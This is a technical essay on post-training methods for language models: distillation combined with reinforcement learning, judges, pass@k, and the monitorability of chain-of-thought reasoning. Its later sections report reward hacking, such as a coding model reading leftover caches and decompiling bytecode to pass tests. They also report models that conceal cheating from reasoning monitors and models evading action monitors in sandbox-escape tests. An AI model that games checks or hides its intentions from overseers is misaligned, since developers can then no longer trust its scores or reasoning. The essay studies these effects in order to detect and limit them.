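The choice of tasks may now matter more than the training recipe. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports no new post-training algorithm. It keeps SFT, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation from over 40 teachers, and credits essentially all the gains to better tasks and environments. The model solves 74.2% of DeepSWE, up from 54.4% for its predecessor, but its architecture and pretraining also changed, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the tasks alone. Reflection also put much of its effort into selecting tasks, cutting several million candidates to nearly one million.

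### When the signals disagree

A teacher may give a rewarded token a lower probability than the student does. Suppose a correct attempt at the algebra problem goes from 3x − 15 = 6 to x − 5 = 2, with that step treated as one token. The student gives it a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1. With two successes in eight attempts, GRPO's advantage is +1.73, while the distillation advantage is log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. The sum is +0.12, so the distillation term almost cancels the reward for reaching the right answer by an unusual route.

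Always following the reward would also be a mistake. In the failed attempt, GRPO penalised the correct opening "3x", while the teacher favoured it. *DiffGate* (2026) finds that disagreement between teacher and student doesn't reliably distinguish correct attempts from wrong ones or show where the decisive error is.

*Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains why agreeing more with a teacher may not help a student. A small step towards the teacher brings the two models' probabilities closer, but it raises the reward only if the teacher favours tokens from which the student goes on to succeed. For example, the teacher might favour an elegant substitution in a maths problem that it could complete but the student couldn't.

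The simplest remedy is to give each signal a fixed weight, which has had mixed results. Adding self-distillation to GRPO this way helped one small model but made several others worse. *Verifiable On-Policy Distillation* (2026) sets the weight separately for each group of attempts. It adds up the teacher's token scores for each attempt, correlates the totals with the checker's rewards, and multiplies the teacher's standardised signal by that correlation, so a correlation of 0.8 keeps most of the signal and zero removes it. When every attempt fails, the rewards don't vary and the correlation can't be computed, so the formula doesn't help on these problems, where GRPO has no signal either.

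Gating replaces the weight with a yes-or-no choice, which can apply to problems, attempts or tokens. *Verify Before You Distill* gates whole problems. If the teacher's attempts at a problem pass the check, the student learns from the teacher. Otherwise, the student trains with GRPO alone.

*Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a correct attempt for distillation only if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and a wrong attempt only if the teacher assigns it a lower one. The student generates these attempts, so on average it assigns them higher probability than the teacher does. The gate will therefore tend to discard correct attempts and keep wrong ones.

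*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) applies the gate to individual tokens. The checker's result determines whether a token's probability may rise or fall, and the teacher's signal determines by how much. In the failed algebra attempt, "−9" would keep its advantage of −3.22, while "3x" would get zero instead of the teacher's small positive advantage or GRPO's penalty. *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a softer gate, which leaves the reward's update unchanged and gives more weight to tokens the teacher favours than to those it disfavours. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026) uses several teachers and assigns each token to at most one of them, which prevents conflicting signals on the same token.

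The large pipelines avoid the problem by using the signals in separate stages. Beam, Motif 3 and Solar Open 2 all leave task rewards out of the merging stage. The specialists have already been trained with the checker's rewards, and the student then learns only from the specialists. This has worked at scale, while the evidence for gates comes mainly from their developers' own experiments. Separate stages are therefore the safer default, and gating whole problems is the easiest refinement to test.

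A stricter rule is needed when a judge prefers a wrong answer. Any available checker should be able to overrule the judge, so the two scores should be multiplied, not averaged. A wrong answer that gets 0 from the checker and 1 from the judge then earns 0 instead of 0.5. *OPOD* (2026) applies this rule by rewarding a teacher's confidence in the final answer only if the answer is right. Reflection also let a judge overrule the checker, but only to lower a score. The judge, a second model, looked for cheating in software solutions that had passed their tests, and a flagged solution earned no more than a failed one of the same length.

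Without a checker, only people can show that a judge has gone wrong. When Reflection first trained Beam for helpfulness, scores on a separate evaluation soon fell sharply because the policy had learned to exploit the reward model. A second attempt stopped improving early. Scores rose throughout training only after Reflection adopted stronger judges, chose harder answers for comparison and fixed the exploits it had found.

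Every two weeks, people also rated the newest model's answers to 200 to 300 prompts, and Reflection used the ratings to recalibrate its judges. Raters cared most about coverage in the early, weak versions and more about focus as the model improved, so a judge calibrated only once would have kept giving coverage too much weight. The final judge predicted that Beam would beat the rival model GLM-5.2 in 56.5% of comparisons, and human raters preferred Beam in 56.3%.

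Rewards for different tasks can also conflict. Some of Beam's tool-use tasks required it to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it began to ask needless questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection added penalties for unnecessary questions and for withholding an answer, and set the size of each penalty by how often its detector agreed with human labels.

### When no stronger teacher exists

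The leading laboratories have no better model to copy, but they can train their own teachers. A specialist whose reinforcement learning is devoted entirely to programming can program better than a general model of the same size, and distillation can then transfer that skill to another model. DeepSeek-V4 and Beam both use this approach. In these pipelines, the gain originally comes from the checkers, judges and environments used to train the specialists.

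A smaller model can also help provide the training signal for a larger one. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) forms a teacher by combining an 8-billion-parameter model with the difference between a 4-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning. Running three models instead of one teacher lengthened each training step by only 20%, from 868 to 1,043 seconds, because generating attempts takes most of the time. Feng and colleagues' results with a similar method suggest that the gains can be substantial, but so far in models far smaller than the leading ones.

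*Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) addresses the same problem with a method that also let a 0.6-billion-parameter student overtake a stronger 8-billion-parameter teacher on one logic puzzle, where the teacher scored 64.5%. Ordinary distillation collapsed midway through training on that puzzle and ended below the teacher.

A developer can also create problems whose answers it knows in advance. Reflection had an agent remove a working feature and its tests from a software project, then asked the policy to rebuild the feature. The original code proves the task is possible. New hidden tests must fail without the feature and pass when the original code is restored, so the developer doesn't need a stronger model to solve the task. DeepSeek trains its model to write tasks, rewarding it for ones that are difficult and free of errors. Other agents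 then attempt each task, and a repair agent adjusts requirements that prove too easy or too hard.

Critiques are another option where an answer key exists, since Qwen3-8B learned about as much from its own critiques, informed by the key, as from GPT-4o's. The hardest problems are those that no specialist solves and that have no known answer. Distillation between specialists can't supply the missing step, and a model's confidence in its own answer is a poor reward. Progress then depends on people who can write a partial solution or recognise a good idea, or on easier versions of the problem that a program can check.

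## Testing whether the extra supervision helped

Suppose the developer with 10,000 mathematics problems adds critiques and revisions to GRPO, and the test score rises by two points. The critiques may have caused the rise, but so may the extra attempts, a lucky random seed, a badly tuned baseline or test problems that resemble the training problems. The following plan checks these explanations in turn:

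1. Tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method, and reproduce its score in a second software framework.
2. Give the baseline as much computation as the new method, including every call to a teacher or critic.
3. Train each version with several random seeds.
4. Test on problems that neither version has trained on.
5. Test in other domains.
6. Repeat the training with the added information removed, and again with it shuffled.

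Testing starts with the baseline because a faulty one makes every later comparison unreliable. A developer who tries ten learning rates for the new method and only one for plain GRPO gives the new method ten chances at a good score. Two independently written frameworks are unlikely to contain the same bug, so a gap of several points between their results, like the one the SFT bugs produced, is a reason to look for a fault. Rahman and colleagues cite 2025 work by Chandak et al. suggesting that underreported baselines may have inflated the apparent benefits of reinforcement learning.

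Matching the computation matters most when the critic is large. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. In the 10,000-problem project, if the critic is the same size as the policy, the critiques and revisions take 102 million tokens, or 16% of the GRPO stage's total. With a critic ten times as large, they take as much computation as 588 million policy tokens, or 92% of that total. A fair comparison would then give GRPO nearly four extra passes through its problems.

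Each seed needs its own training run, because sampling new answers from one trained model measures only the noise in the test. Suppose that scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of one point. With three runs per version, the gap between the two averages must reach about 2.3 points before a gap that large would occur less than 5% of the time by chance alone. With ten runs per version, the threshold falls to about 0.9 points, so the developer's two-point rise would pass with ten runs but not with three.

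The developer should hold out whole problems, as SDPO's reused problems showed, and use a separate validation set to choose which checkpoint to report. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) cites two findings about transfer to other domains. Huan et al. found that reinforcement learning on mathematics transferred to other fields better than SFT did, while Cheng et al. found that the transfer was uneven and that rarer kinds of task needed their own training data. An average over several domains can therefore hide a loss in one of them.

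The control runs come last because they are worth the compute only if a gain remains after the other checks. Each one keeps part of the new method and removes another.

| Control run | What stays the same | What an equal gain would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Replace each critique with "incorrect" | The extra attempt | Trying again was enough |
| Swap critiques between attempts at the same problem | Information about the problem | The diagnosis of the particular attempt added nothing |
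| Swap critiques between problems | The length, tone and layout of the critiques | Their content added nothing |
| Draw the rewards at random | The problems and the training procedure | Knowing which answers were right added nothing |

### More first-time successes, fewer solvable problems

The score itself can mislead if it counts only one attempt per problem. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The usual way to estimate it is to make n attempts, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and calculate

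pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all wrong. If the policy solves the algebra problem in two of eight attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 6/8 = 0.25 and pass@4 is 1 − 15/70 = 0.79. Putting the observed success rate into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ would give 0.68 for pass@4, and that shortcut gives too low a figure on average.

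Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@64 at the same time. Take a test of ten problems, five easier and five harder, with these invented success rates:

| | Easier problems | Harder problems | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 2% | 21.0 | 47.4 | 56.6 | 86.3 |
| After training | 80% | 0.2% | 40.1 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 56.0 |

The model is now twice as reliable on the easier problems but only a tenth as likely to solve the harder ones. This helps someone who asks it a question once, but hurts a developer who planned to sample 64 attempts and let a checker pick out a correct one. It also hurts a developer who planned more reinforcement learning, because a group of eight attempts at a harder problem will now almost never contain a success.

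### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in Qwen and Llama models trained with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as the number of attempts, k, rose into the tens or hundreds, the original models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Results in programming and visual reasoning were similar. In one run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

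They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model better at what it can already do but adds no new reasoning. On AIME 2024, the original model could solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could. The trained model's solutions were also about as probable under the original model as the likelier of the original's own solutions, though only two problems were checked. Distillation gave a different result, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, beating the model it started from at every k.

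A model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore checked the models' reasoning on problems they rarely solved. Of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the original model produced at least one sound solution for 24, and the trained model for 23. Programming problems are hard to solve by guessing, because a program must pass all its tests.

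They also ruled out some simpler explanations. Sampling the trained model more randomly, to match the original's entropy, did not close the gap at large k. Increasing the number of attempts per problem in training from eight to 32 helped only slightly. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results, so a quirk of GRPO is unlikely to be the cause.

Other researchers have replied by questioning both the measure and the amount of training. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) summarises studies in which reinforcement learning did improve reasoning when the measure covered the working as well as the answer. It also cites a study in which longer, carefully controlled training extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues had themselves left open whether much larger runs would overtake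 the original model.

Part of the dispute is about how many attempts to allow before concluding that a model can't solve a problem. If training raises the success rate on a problem from one in a million to one in two, the ability looks new at pass@256, but pass@10,000,000 shows that the original model could already solve it. Nobody could have used the original model for that problem, so calling the change "sharpening" is correct but understates its value. The results of Yue and colleagues establish a loss in pass@k at values of k that are practical to run. They don't establish a limit on what the far larger training runs behind current commercial models can achieve.

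Cai and colleagues tested whether a little outside help could move the limit. Each of their three training rounds had these steps:

1. Sample 256 attempts per problem, with three random seeds, to find the problems that the model solves only after many attempts or not at all.
2. Run SFT on a stronger model's solutions to 20 of these problems, half of them rarely solved and half just out of reach.
3. Run GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include both reachable and very hard ones.

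Training with the extra supervision raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models, across five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models and three mathematics tests. It also raised pass@1. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, which agrees with the findings of Yue and colleagues.

This looks like good evidence for combining a few demonstrations with reinforcement learning, but the main comparison includes only three versions of each model: the original, one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and one trained with the full curriculum. A fourth version, trained on the curriculum's problems without the worked solutions, would help separate the effect of the solutions from the effect of the choice of problems. Two of the tests also have only 30 problems each. Still, the result fits the earlier finding that SFT adds correct approaches and reinforcement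 learning then makes the model choose among them more reliably.

### Gains that depend on the model family

The control with random rewards checks whether a model improves even when the reward carries no information about which answers are right. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shao et al. (not the DeepSeek paper on proofs) in which random or incorrect rewards sometimes worked as well as correct ones. The study also found that techniques that succeeded on one model family often failed on others. Most of the examples involve Qwen models, which are the only models tested in many papers on reasoning.

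Rahman and colleagues' experiments show how little information some of these models need. They trained models on just eight problems, repeated many times, and recorded when the training reward came within 1% of its maximum.

| Model | Eight problems from | Steps until reward levelled off | Gain on MATH-500 by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mathematics | 302 | +29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 170 | +32.1 |
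| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Mathematics | 55 | +10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Graph puzzles | 150 | +21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Graph puzzles | 29 | +9.1 |

Eight puzzles about graphs can't teach a model enough mathematics to raise its score by 21 points. The training must have drawn out something the model already had, such as a habit of working step by step, or taught it to format answers so the checker accepts them. The comparison between model families is slightly uneven here because the Llama models were already instruction-tuned and had less to learn about format.

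Format can't explain everything, though. The Llama models reached a perfect training reward sooner than the Qwen models and their attempts stayed more varied, but their reasoning often didn't support their answers, which suggests they were memorising. When some of the answer keys were wrong, Llama's training reward rose almost as fast as when they were all correct. After more pretraining on mathematics, a Llama model behaved much more like Qwen, so the difference probably comes from the pretraining data rather than the architecture.

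A gain on Qwen alone is therefore weak evidence that critiques or a new kind of distillation helped. The method should also improve a model family pretrained on less mathematics, and it should beat a run with random rewards on each model. If random rewards produce most of the gain, the critiques added little.

### When a passing test is the failure

A model can also pass unseen problems in ways that the developer didn't intend. Cursor trained Composer 2.5 to rebuild features deleted from software projects, much as Reflection trained Beam, and used tests to determine the reward. As the model improved, it found other ways to recover what was missing. In one case it found a leftover cache from a Python type-checker, worked out the file format, and read the signature of a deleted function. In another it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct another company's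 programming interface.

More hidden tests wouldn't catch this, because recovered code can be correct. The score measures skill at finding leftover code, when the developer meant to measure skill at writing software. Cursor found and diagnosed the cases with what it calls "agentic monitoring tools". It gives no further detail, but the evidence must have come from the model's actions rather than the test results.

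A developer can check for shortcuts in two ways. One is to read transcripts of successful attempts, by hand or with a monitoring model. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, manually reviews transcripts for its published capability evaluations because cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. The other is to delete leftover caches and compiled files, run the same tasks again and compare the scores. If success falls from 70% to 55%, up to 15 percentage points of the original score may have depended on those files. Extra supervision makes both checks more important, because a method that helps a model learn in general can also help it learn shortcuts.

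### Whether the visible reasoning is still evidence

Transcripts are most useful when they include the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring that reasoning as far more effective, in many cases, than monitoring only actions and outputs. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) gives a reason to expect this. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, uses the written text as working memory to hold intermediate results during a long series of dependent steps. The argument applies less to short reasoning, which a model can complete without writing anything down.

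Supervising a model's written reasoning can make that reasoning weaker evidence. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI reduced a model's reward during training when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. Light training of this kind produced more capable and better-behaved models, but with heavier training the models kept cheating at a significant rate and stopped writing down their intentions.

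GRPO's arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that passing the tests earns 1 and that the monitor subtracts 1 if it reads a plan to cheat. Four attempts at a programming task might go as follows:

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, fails | 0 | −0.58 |
| Honest, fails | 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 1 − 1 = 0 | −0.58 |
| Cheats without mentioning it | 1 | +1.73 |

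The update reinforces only the cheating that doesn't show in the reasoning. A monitor that also recognised cheating in the submitted code would change the last row, but it wouldn't depend on the reasoning.

Google has measured a similar effect. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), an online post, quotes the safety card for Google's model Gemini 4 Argon, which analyses a small training run that was not part of any product. The training put pressure on the model's reasoning text. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26% in relative terms, while words associated with hacking fell by 61%. The share of hacks never mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever assigned the reward, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. The pressure on the text is therefore the likely cause, although the comparison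 involves only one small run.

A model's written reasoning may also become less informative even when training doesn't penalise it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a study from OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) examined this indirectly by measuring how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well they can control what their reasoning says when asked to. Models that predicted text better after pretraining were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase models' control over their reasoning text. Wang, Low and colleagues call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity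 is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover collects other evidence for the link with pretraining.

The finding about reinforcement learning differs from an earlier result from OpenAI, which reported in March 2026 that control over the reasoning increased with model size but fell quickly with more post-training and longer thinking. That result came partly from two families of open models, while the later study looked at how particular kinds of training affect control. Developers should therefore measure how each new training stage affects control rather than assume it will rise or fall.

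AISI reached a similarly worrying conclusion after testing leading models before their release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows. When told to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, recent models also evaded a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier models did, so watching actions alone is not yet a full replacement for reading the reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they had expected.

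None of these studies tested the critiques, step scores or informed teachers that developers use to improve mathematical reasoning, so the claim that such methods make reasoning less reliable as evidence is an inference. It is strongest for a judge or process reward model that reads the working and penalises visible shortcuts, because OpenAI and Google studied much the same training pressure. It is weaker for a score that only checks arithmetic, because a model gets no extra reward for concealing a sound calculation. The model could still learn to write neat steps that play no part in reaching the answer.

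Training on revisions can cause a related problem even when no penalty is used. If the revisions rely on a leaked answer, as in the sphere and cone example, training on them teaches the policy to write working that doesn't show where the answer came from. Self-distillation can also remove expressions of doubt, which might have been useful to a monitor. None of these experiments measured whether monitors did worse as a result.

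Rahman and colleagues, however, found that SFT on long reasoning made a model's steps support its answers better. This is only a partial check, because steps can justify an answer without being how the model reached it. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) rewarded reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor or any labels. Reasoning became easier to monitor in all three models they tested, which had become harder to monitor for different reasons, including one trained against a monitor. Training on the reasoning text is therefore not harmful in itself, and much depends on what the reward favours.

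Developers can limit the risk by leaving the reasoning unscored, as Deng and colleagues did when they rewarded only the step that followed it. Rewarding the output may still affect the reasoning, so this needs testing too. One way is to leave a shortcut in some tasks, such as a file containing the answer, and record how often the model uses it and how often that use appears in its reasoning. The developer would run this test on both the model trained with step scores or critiques and the matched baseline. If each model uses the file in 100 attempts, and this appears in the reasoning in 90 of the baseline's attempts but only 60 of the new model's, the extra supervision has made the reasoning less useful as evidence, even if the mathematics score has gone up.
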